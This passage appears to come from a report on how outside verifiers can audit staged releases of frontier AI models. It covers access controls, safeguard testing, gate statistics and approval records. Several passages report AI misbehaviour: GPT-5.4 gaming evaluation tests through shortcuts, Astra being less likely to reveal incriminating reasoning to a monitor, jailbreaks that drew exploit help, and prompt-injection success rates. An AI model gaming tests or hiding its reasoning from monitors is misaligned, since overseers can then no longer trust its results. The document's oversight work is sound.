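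Some delay is normal. OpenAI tells customers that a change to an API project's Daybreak access can take about 15 minutes to take effect, and a change to a user's role about 10. The verifier can treat a delay longer than the published figure as a deviation. The test should include sessions already open when the order was given, keys issued before it, and any agent that was in the middle of a long task. Systems sometimes check permission only at login, so a person who never logs out keeps access.

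The verifier also has to confirm that each tier receives the safeguards the developer promised for it. It can choose harmless requests that the tiers should treat differently and send the same set from an account in each tier. One refusal is weak evidence because a model may answer the same request differently on a second try. The verifier should compare results across the whole set and read the safeguard configuration that the serving system applied to each request. The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their safeguards cannot replace this check because they measure how well a safeguard works when it is on and don't show which accounts have it on.

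### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* puts the number at 40 technology firms. The model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could use such a model.

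On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation its reporters had viewed. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), repeating Bloomberg, said the group still had access.

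Anthropic confirmed to reporters only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The number of people involved, what they did with the model and when they lost access remained unverified. So did a claim, repeated in TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, that the same group had used other unreleased Anthropic models.

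If Bloomberg's account is right, people without approval were using the model from the first day. A verifier who asked for the list of approved organisations that day could have received an accurate one that included every Glasswing member but nobody from the forum.

Testing the main route might not have helped either. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform rather than Anthropic's production API. The API could have refused every outsider while the forum's members used the model elsewhere. To catch this, a verifier would need to include the vendor environment in its list of routes and have access to the logs there. It would also need to match sessions with named people who had a reason to use the model, because an unauthorized person can use a valid account.

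### The June order on foreign nationals

Anthropic released two more models on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it says share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A verifier who confirmed only which underlying model was running could not have told them apart.

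Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

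A developer can usually see a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. They can make a French engineer who works in Chicago and pays with an American card look American, or an American on holiday in Paris look foreign. Nationality is harder to check for business accounts, because the customer is a company and the order applied to the individuals using its account.

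Anthropic could not restrict the models to Americans, and nobody could have verified such a restriction. If Anthropic had tried to impose it by blocking foreign addresses, a verifier would have had no list of permitted people to check users against. The verifier could have asked a foreign national in the United States to try the model. An answer would have exposed a failure, but a refusal would have established little about the millions of other accounts.

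By contrast, a suspension for everyone is easy to verify, because any request that either model served after the cut-off is a deviation, no matter who sent it. But the suspension also cut Americans off from a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A claim that access was shut off for everyone still needs to list the models it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes those who kept access as selected domestic partners. The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so continued access to Mythos Preview did not necessarily breach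 it. But a verifier who wrote that "Mythos" was switched off would have misled readers.

Anthropic restored access to the two models in steps. On 26 June, the government approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own products and platform. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as soon as possible. To check that access had been restored, a verifier would therefore have needed a separate date for each route.

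The 26 June approval based access on whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, which Anthropic could observe, instead of on nationality. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how those organisations treated their foreign employees during the four days before the controls ended. A verifier could have checked the list without learning whether the organisations met the original nationality condition.

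Customers could also have confirmed the cut-off. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead, and a verifier could compare a few of those records with Anthropic's cut-off time.

### GPT-6 Astra's tiers

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and designated it the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, general users would get Astra with its standard safeguards. A small group of alpha testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted defenders, would follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the launch began with a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with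 paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of alpha testers or the criteria for choosing them. It also says that accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses more cybersecurity requests, but it doesn't explain what puts an account in that group. These accounts are in effect another tier, and their users may not know they are in it.

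OpenAI has published more about Daybreak, which already had a vetting process. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company added levels of identity verification in April 2026, and The Stack reports that it introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. Red is for more advanced work, including authorised attacks on a company's own systems.

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan and a hardware security key. Persona, an identity verification company, checks businesses before OpenAI reviews their eligibility. OpenAI also lists factors such as identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It gives no weights or thresholds for these factors, and its support staff cannot tell rejected applicants about the checks behind the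 result.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping some of these criteria private, because publishing a threshold would help malicious applicants meet it. But a verifier could still read the criteria in confidence and check whether OpenAI applied them.

The safeguards attached to each tier also differ from the September plan. OpenAI says on later help pages that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue unless the customer's workspace or API organisation has approval for Red. It also says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals under Blue. A verifier with only the September announcement could report a deviation where OpenAI had not yet made the change, so the verifier needs a dated table of tiers and safeguards for each model.

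Approval alone doesn't loosen anything. The controls start switched off, an administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects, and the user or program then has to turn Daybreak on for the request. For Astra, the verifier could send the same harmless security questions from four accounts:

- one without Daybreak
- one with Blue switched on in an organisation approved only for Blue
- one with Red switched on
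- one approved for Red but with Daybreak switched off

Going by OpenAI's help pages, only the third should get fewer refusals. The verifier would then repeat the test in the application and the API, because administrators configure them separately.

Access controls can also block legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate defensive work. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, people who had passed verification reported losing Daybreak Blue on 19 August. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported losing access without warning after having it for more than a month.

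OpenAI has since said that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, which may explain these posts. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check. If it had, their approvals would have looked normal, because the faulty check produced them. A verifier can guard against this by repeating the identity check for a few approved accounts.

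### What makes an access condition checkable

A verifier can check an access condition if it depends on an observable attribute, the developer names the source for that attribute, and each decision leaves a record. The table applies these criteria to conditions from the June order and Daybreak. The last column lists what a verifier would ask for, which the companies may not keep.

| Condition | Observable attribute | Source | Record of each decision |
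|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an approved organisation | Login through that organisation's account | The approved list and the organisation's user directory | Date of approval, and who gave it |
| Has a hardware security key | A key registered to the account | Signed information from the key about its model | Time and result of registration |
| Is 18 or over | Date of birth | An identity document | Pass or fail, with the date of the check |
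| Is not a foreign national | None in ordinary account data | A passport or similar document, which the developer would have to collect | None without that document |
| Can strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem | None until someone defines it | A reviewer's judgement | The reviewer's written reasons |

When a condition depends on judgement, the verifier can still confirm that a named reviewer wrote down reasons before access began, and can ask a second reviewer to decide some of the same applications without seeing the first decision. If the two often disagree, they probably interpret the condition differently. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the approved applicants are trustworthy.

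### Limiting the privacy cost

The easiest way to make access conditions checkable is to collect more information about people, which puts their privacy at risk. Individuals who apply for Daybreak also go through Persona, according to a user in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, who completed the check and was still refused. In 2025, another OpenAI customer, Mike, complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that the company denied him access without a useful explanation after he handed over identity documents. These individual complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, but applicants take the privacy risk before they know whether they will get access.

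Monitoring can also hurt a developer's standing with customers. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that the policy had this effect. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a later system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data. A verifier can usually work with such a system, because to test access it needs to know which account used which model and when, but hardly ever what the person asked.

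The verifier seldom needs the identity documents either. The identity company can report whether a user is 18 or over, with a date, and the verifier can compare that result with the developer's decision. To let the verifier match accounts between the access list and the logs, the developer can replace each account name with a code computed using a secret key, so that the same account has the same code in both. Without the key, a code computed from an email address would give little protection, because anyone could compute the codes for a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

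Because the developer produces the codes, it could hide an outsider by giving that person's account the code of a permitted one. To check for this, the verifier should pick some entries at random and look at the originals on the developer's premises, without taking copies. In the invented rollout, the verifier would also ask to identify the seven accounts that nobody had permission to use, leaving the great majority of the 8,640 under their codes.

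The choice of access condition affects privacy more than any of these techniques. If access is limited to approved organisations, each employer can vouch for its own staff, and the developer may not need to see any passports. Enforcing the June order person by person would have required everyone who wanted to use Fable 5, including Americans, to prove their nationality.

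## Recalculating the measurements behind a decision to expand

After matching sessions with accounts, the verifier knows that permitted users produced 30,000 sessions in stage two of the hypothetical rollout. Suppose the dashboard for the second gate shows no serious safeguard failures in those sessions and a result of "pass". The verifier must then recalculate that result from the sessions themselves and determine whether a stage of that size could have revealed a problem.

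### Repeating the gate's calculation

The verifier first obtains the criterion as it stood before stage two began. In the example, the developer needs 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The written criterion should also state which sessions count, who decides whether a failure is serious, what happens to sessions that nobody can classify, and when the developer will calculate the result. If it omits any of these, the developer may have decided it after seeing the data. The verifier can then calculate the result under each reasonable choice and report whether the conclusion changes.

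With no failures, the formula used earlier for sampling exposure changes gives a minimum of 29,956 sessions, which 30,000 exceeds by only 44. If 45 of the sessions were duplicates, or were blank because the user opened the application and typed nothing, the release did not meet the criterion. Adding the 700 staff sessions and 300 evaluator sessions would hide the shortfall, although neither group resembles the public.

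Next, the verifier obtains the raw transcripts, monitoring alerts and reviewers' individual labels. These should come from the serving logs, because somebody may already have filtered the table that feeds the dashboard. This test requires reading what people asked, so the verifier will probably have to do it on the developer's premises, with names removed.

Some transcripts may not exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company monitors Astra for unauthorised actions while keeping its promises not to retain certain customers' data, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. A verifier should count sessions without transcripts separately, since nobody can relabel them.

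For the rest, the verifier draws a random sample and has its own reviewers label each session without seeing the first label, because people tend to agree with a judgement already in front of them. Relabelling can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Disqualifying those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

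A random sample is unlikely to reveal failures that the first reviewers missed, because there are so few to find. If 1 in 10,000 sessions contains a failure, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. The verifier can instead mix transcripts of known failures, produced by testers, into the developer's ordinary review queue. If the reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. This may overestimate the catch rate for real failures, since staged ones are often more blatant.

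Finally, the verifier recomputes the rate and its interval and compares them with those on the dashboard. One relabelled session can reverse the decision, because a single failure in 30,000 sessions gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 6,300, well short of the criterion.

A recalculation from stored records should match the developer's figure exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. Rerunning a test on the model may not produce an exact match, because models' answers vary unavoidably from run to run, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The report calls such reruns replication testing. The assessor needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Because of the cost, assessors usually rerun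 only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A gate passed by a margin of 44 sessions would be close enough to its threshold to justify a rerun.

Rerunning an evaluation can catch errors that recalculating its scores would repeat. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Recalculating the scores from the stored answers would have produced the same wrong numbers.

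### Whether the stage could have revealed a problem

Suppose the verifier learns that reviewers read only 3,000 of the 30,000 sessions, chosen at random, and that "no failures" refers only to those 3,000. The dashboard's denominator is then ten times too large. From 3,000 sessions without a failure, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at exactly the gate's limit of 1 in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 sessions. A model that fails at five times that rate would have a 22% chance.

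The table shows the upper limit that different numbers of clean sessions support. The last column allows for reviewers who miss a fifth of failures.

| Sessions reviewed, no failure found | Upper limit if review catches every failure | Upper limit if review catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,014 | 1 in 8,011 |
| 37,446 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

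If review catches 80% of failures, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 shows up as 0.8 in 10,000. The developer then needs 37,446 clean sessions, but stage two has only 30,000. No result from this stage could have met the criterion, and the verifier could have worked that out before the stage began. The developer would have to extend the stage, improve the review, or choose a looser criterion and disclose the change.

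The gate can also fail a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in 30,000 sessions. The developer would then have a strong incentive to decide that the failure wasn't serious. It is better for the written rule to cover this case in advance. One failure in about 47,400 sessions would also meet the criterion, so the rule could allow the developer to continue the stage until it reaches that number.

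All of these figures assume that sessions are independent, which they rarely are. The 30,000 sessions came from 8,590 accounts, and the same person tends to ask similar things. Suppose one customer's script ran the same task 6,000 times. If the model handles the task safely once, it will probably do so every time, so the verifier learns little more from all those runs than from one. Counting them as one leaves 24,001 sessions and an upper limit of about 1 in 8,000.

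The verifier can't estimate how strongly failures cluster if there are no failures. A cautious alternative is to count accounts instead of sessions. If none of the 8,590 accounts had a failure, fewer than about 1 in 2,870 similar accounts would have one over a stage of this length. This claim is weaker than the criterion's, but it requires no assumption about sessions within an account.

Repeated looks at the data cause a different problem. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit, and the developer adjusts something trivial and restarts the count after each failure. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 23%. A rolling rule, under which the release passes as soon as the latest 29,956 sessions are without a failure, is worse, because the same model would pass about 80% of the time over 300,000 sessions.

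A restart is legitimate if the developer has fixed the fault, since the new count then covers a different system. The verifier should check what changed and use the monitoring software's query logs to count how often the developer ran the calculation. A developer that wants to run it five times can set a stricter confidence level of 99% for each run. This keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5%, but raises the minimum to 46,050 clean sessions.

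Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose that 2% of sessions by the general public are attempts to get around the safeguards, and that 1% of those attempts succeed. The safeguards would then fail in 1 in 5,000 public sessions, twice the limit. If only 0.05% of stage two's sessions are such attempts, the stage contains about 15 of them. There is an 86% chance that none succeeds, so the gate will probably open. But 15 unsuccessful attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 18%.

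The verifier should ask how many sessions were attempts to defeat the safeguards and how many of those attempts succeeded. An overall failure rate combines these two figures, so it can be low because few users tried to defeat the safeguards, even if the safeguards are weak.

### Rare harms and adversarial testing

One could object that small stages are useless against the harms that matter most. If a model gave decisive help with a major cyberattack in one session out of a million, the developer would need about three million clean sessions to rule out that rate. If stage three's 200,000 accounts used the model as often as stage two's did, they would produce about 600,000 sessions. Only the full release would produce enough, and by then the developer would have no further stage to hold back.

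The usual reply is that developers combine stages with adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Testers don't have to wait for a real attacker. If they make 3,000 varied attempts and none succeeds, the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. If 2% of public sessions were similar attempts, they would cause failures in fewer than 1 in 50,000 sessions. That limit is much tighter than stage two can provide, and it requires only a tenth as many trials.

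But it depends on the testers' attacks resembling those of real attackers, who can adapt and try again. OpenAI accounts for this in one set of tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. The outside firm Gray Swan likewise estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would make Astra follow malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Its estimate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

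Testers' findings also depend on the information they have. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI could use the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it then added mitigations. The two efforts may not have applied the same threshold, but a verifier should be wary of treating one team's failure to find jailbreaks as a measurement of how well the safeguards work.

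The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows both the value and the limits of the combination. In an account of the launch, Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Within three days of release, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit them.

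Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. It reports that several found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the testers hadn't missed anything very dangerous. A verifier still can't calculate a failure rate from "thousands of hours" of testing, because they can't tell from the hours how many different attacks the testers tried.

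I find the reply convincing for known kinds of attack.

 Stages remain useful for failures that nobody thought to test for, especially if they are common among ordinary users.

### Recomputing published safeguard figures

Developers publish figures from adversarial tests when they release a model. The table lists three such claims about Astra and Fable 5, and what a verifier would need beyond the announcement to check each one.

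| Claim | What the announcement gives | What a verifier would need to recompute or confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations | The percentage, and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Requests and refusals for each model, the prompts, the labelling rule, attempts per prompt |
| Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report | "Over 99% of cases" | Attempts and blocks, the variations tested, the rule for deciding that a leak was harmless |
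| The US testing centre CAISI agrees that Fable 5's safeguards are extraordinarily strong | One sentence by Anthropic | CAISI's own account of the versions, methods, effort and findings |

The precision of the Astra figure depends on how many requests OpenAI used. The 95% confidence interval around 91.5% would be about 87% to 95% with 200 requests and about 90% to 93% with 2,000.

OpenAI's system card, published two days after the announcement, describes its jailbreak tests in more detail. The static tests use a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI reports the refusal rates with 95% intervals. It ran the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with the model, so the results measure only one layer of protection. A verifier would first have to confirm that the 91.5% comes from these tests.

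If it does, some of the gap between 59% and 91.5% in the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to do badly on prompts written to defeat them. A set written to defeat Astra could narrow the gap.

Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to test whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks. A verifier should ask for the results from each half separately. An average of 91.5% could come from 99% on the familiar attacker and 84% on the new one, and the 84% would better indicate how well Astra resists attacks after release.

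Outsiders can also partly recompute one of the card's results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and used a monitor to flag serious unauthorised behaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, giving rates of 0.063% and 0.135%, which match those OpenAI reports. The 95% intervals, roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, don't overlap.

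A verifier can use those counts to check the arithmetic, but not whether the labels are correct. OpenAI's monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to behaviour becoming harder to detect. To check, a verifier could have reviewers relabel a sample from both models based only on the models' actions, without knowing which model produced each example.

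OpenAI's playbook has a reasonable checklist for reporting such figures. It recommends that outside evaluators state the claim they are testing, what the tests contain, the exact system and safeguards, the number of attempts and amount of computing allowed, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and their checks for distorted results. It allows omissions for security or confidentiality. A reader needs the same information to interpret the 91.5% in the September announcement, even though the announcement is not an outside evaluation.

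To check the "over 99%" figure for Fable 5, a third party would first need to know how many attempts it is based on. If none succeeded, 299 attempts would be enough to support the figure at 95% confidence. If one succeeded, at least 473 would be needed. The attempts would also have to vary in the ways an attacker might vary the technique, since sending Amazon's prompt 473 times would be close to a single test.

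The remaining cases depend on judgement. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. A blind reviewer with cybersecurity expertise could check this, but would need a rule for what counts as help. In a later post proposing a way to grade jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed framework for describing their severity.

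A classifier can also achieve a high block rate more easily if it blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more benign coding and debugging work, but its June post doesn't quantify the increase. The verifier would need to know how often the classifier misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, with both rates measured on the same version.

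Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the account to Anthropic but quotes "extraordinarily strong" as the researchers' own description. Anthropic's sentence doesn't establish that they used those words. CAISI does not appear to have published its own account of the tests.

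Even if the wording is accurate, it covers the safeguards both before and after the fix, so it can't show that the fix made a difference. A verifier could ask CAISI directly which versions it tested, for how long, with what access, and what it found.

The reported reasons for lifting the export controls don't include the missing measured failure rate for the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments.

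Outsiders have similar trouble with other published results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. The analysis adds that this problem is common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test material that may have leaked into training.

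### CrowdStrike's failed update

A check can also pass because nothing could make it fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

The update was a file of rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's program on each computer, called the sensor, compares activity on the machine with these rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Before July, every rule of this type had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

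One of the new rules on 19 July specified an actual value for that field. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, the software that checks rules before release, checked the file as if the sensor would supply all 21 values, and passed it. When the sensor tried to read the twenty-first value, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed the computer.

According to its preliminary review, CrowdStrike based the release partly on a stress test the rule type had passed, trust in the validator, and four earlier rules of the same type that had worked as expected in March and April. But none of those four rules used the twenty-first field, so they would not have revealed the fault however many machines ran them.

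Repeating the validator's check on the new file would have produced another pass, because the validator's assumption was wrong. The simplest way for a reviewer to find the error would have been to compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the sensor's code. The reviewer could also have read the 12 automated test cases, noticed that all of them had a wildcard in the last field, and asked for a test with a real value there. CrowdStrike has since added such tests for every field of every rule type.

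Another option was to load the new file onto a few test computers running the actual sensor. This fault was easy to trigger, unlike a safeguard failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Even if the file had crashed only half of machines, testing it on five would have revealed the problem 97% of the time.

A small first stage would have worked for the same reason. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike sent new versions of its sensor software to its own staff and then to early adopters before general release, but did not do this for its rapid rule updates. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages too, with monitoring before each expansion to a wider group. A reviewer who asked for every kind of update the company could send to customers, and how it released each one, would have found the gap without running any tests.

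## Showing that results were examined and acted on

Suppose the approver at the second gate of the invented rollout signed before the expansion, and the verifier's recalculation of the figures confirms that the release met the criterion. The verifier still needs evidence of what people did with the figures to test the third and fourth claims, that someone examines the output against a criterion and that the result determines exposure.

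### What financial auditors ask about a review

Financial auditors face this problem with *management review controls*, in which a manager compares figures with expected values and looks into large differences. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that confirming a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that such a control works. An auditor can't tell from a signature what the manager looked at, how large a difference had to be to cause concern, or whether anyone followed up on differences that large.

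The PCAOB's staff wrote the alert because auditors often tested controls badly. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by its report on 2010 inspections, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Inspectors frequently cited inadequate testing of management reviews, among other failures. Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles* notes some improvement in the 2018 inspections, but the PCAOB kept the subject as a focus for 2019.

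The alert gives the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares expenses with last year's figures and with the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor first assesses whether the threshold is low enough to catch an error that matters. For selected months, the auditor then repeats the analysis using the same information the controller used, and compares the resulting list of differences with the controller's. Finally, the auditor sits in on some of the meetings or reads their summaries, inspects what the chief financial officer saw, and evaluates the conclusions and any corrective action.

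A rollout verifier can do the same with the analyst who prepares the gate report and the approver who receives it. The alert's advice on *precision*, meaning how small a problem a review can detect, also applies here. A review of detailed figures is generally more precise than a review of totals. Suppose monitoring flags 0.2% of all sessions, and the approver investigates only if that rate doubles. If the API accounts for 5% of sessions, its own rate could rise from 0.2% to 4% and the overall rate would reach only 0.39%, so even an approver who read every report carefully would not investigate.

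The alert also rates a procedure that prevents or detects errors as more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences. Some gate meetings are probably of the less precise kind, in which the analyst explains each anomaly, everyone accepts the explanation, and nobody asks whether the anomaly is a reason to delay the rollout.

### Tracing results to decisions

The verifier traces each adverse result, meaning one that fails a gate criterion or crosses an alert threshold, forward to a decision. The list of adverse results should come from the monitoring software and the incident tracker, not the gate report, because somebody chose which results to put in that report.

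Suppose stage three of the example rollout produces 600,000 sessions and 40 adverse results, three of which are serious safeguard failures. For each adverse result, the verifier asks who saw it, when, what they concluded and what changed. Staff fixed the cause of nine, closed 26 with a written reason, and left five without any entry. The five are deviations if the procedure required a response. The verifier also needs to read the reasons given for the 26. If 19 of them have the same two-word reason, all entered within ten minutes, somebody probably closed them without examining each one.

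Three failures in 600,000 sessions would satisfy the gate's limit on the failure rate, since they put the true rate below about 1 in 77,000. But the gate also requires that no severe incident is open, and an engineer can meet that requirement by closing an incident on the morning of the decision. The verifier should list the incidents that staff closed in the week before each gate and check whether anyone reopened them, or opened similar ones, soon afterwards.

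The verifier also traces each expansion back to the results the approver could see at the time, which a dashboard may no longer show if it has refreshed since. Suppose the approver signed when the latest report covered only the first 27,000 of stage two's 30,000 sessions. With no failures, those sessions support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 9,000, which doesn't meet the criterion. If the remaining 3,000 sessions were also clean, the final figures would meet it, but the approver would still have made the decision without the required evidence.

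Most document systems log who opened which file and when. If the approver signed three minutes after an eighty-page report arrived, she didn't read all of it first. A log entry doesn't prove that she read the report, and a missing entry doesn't prove that she never saw the results, because the analyst may have presented them on a screen. In that case there should be slides and an attendance list.

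A director can apply the same test to a claimed approval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes an allegation by the journalist Ronan Farrow that in late 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. According to Farrow, board member Helen Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Outsiders can't check his account without the panel's records.

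### Asking the reviewer about an anomaly

The verifier should choose a real anomaly from the data and ask the approver about it, because everyone will answer yes to "Do you review the results carefully?" For example, the number of requests blocked by the safeguards might have halved for one afternoon in stage two. The verifier asks the approver how she interpreted the drop before showing her any records, then compares her answer with the notes and messages from that week.

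If she remembers that a filter restarted and that she asked an engineer to check the sessions in between, there should be a restart in the system log and a message to the engineer. If she has never heard of the drop, either the report left it out or she didn't notice it, and the verifier can check the report to find out which. People forget, so the interview should take place within a few weeks of the gate and cover several anomalies.

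The verifier can also usefully ask the approver what result would have made her hold the release. If she names a figure close to the written criterion, she has probably used that criterion. If she says she would "look at the whole picture", she may still decide carefully, but the verifier has no fixed criterion to test her decisions against.

The analyst who prepared the report should answer the same questions separately from the approver. The Center for Audit Quality's *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020) draws on interviews with outside auditors, held without the company's management present. An analyst may likewise be more willing to describe a rushed review when the approver isn't in the room.

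### Counting overrides

The verifier should start with the developer's list of overrides, then compare every gate result with the criterion in force at the time. Each expansion after a failed result should count as an override, whatever the developer called it.

Some overrides happen before the result reaches the approver. In the invented rollout, staff could turn a failure into a pass by:

- loosening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000
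- relabelling a serious failure as a minor one
- excluding a group of sessions from the count
- closing an incident without fixing its cause

Any of these changes can be right, for example if a reviewer mislabelled a session. The verifier checks whether the change came after somebody had seen the result, and whether the release would have failed without it. If both are true, the change belongs on the list of overrides, with the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.

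The override rate should be calculated only over gates where a release failed at least one criterion. Suppose a developer reports two overrides in thirty gates, or 7%. If the releases met every criterion at the other 28 gates, the developer overrode both gates where a release failed, so the rate is 100%.

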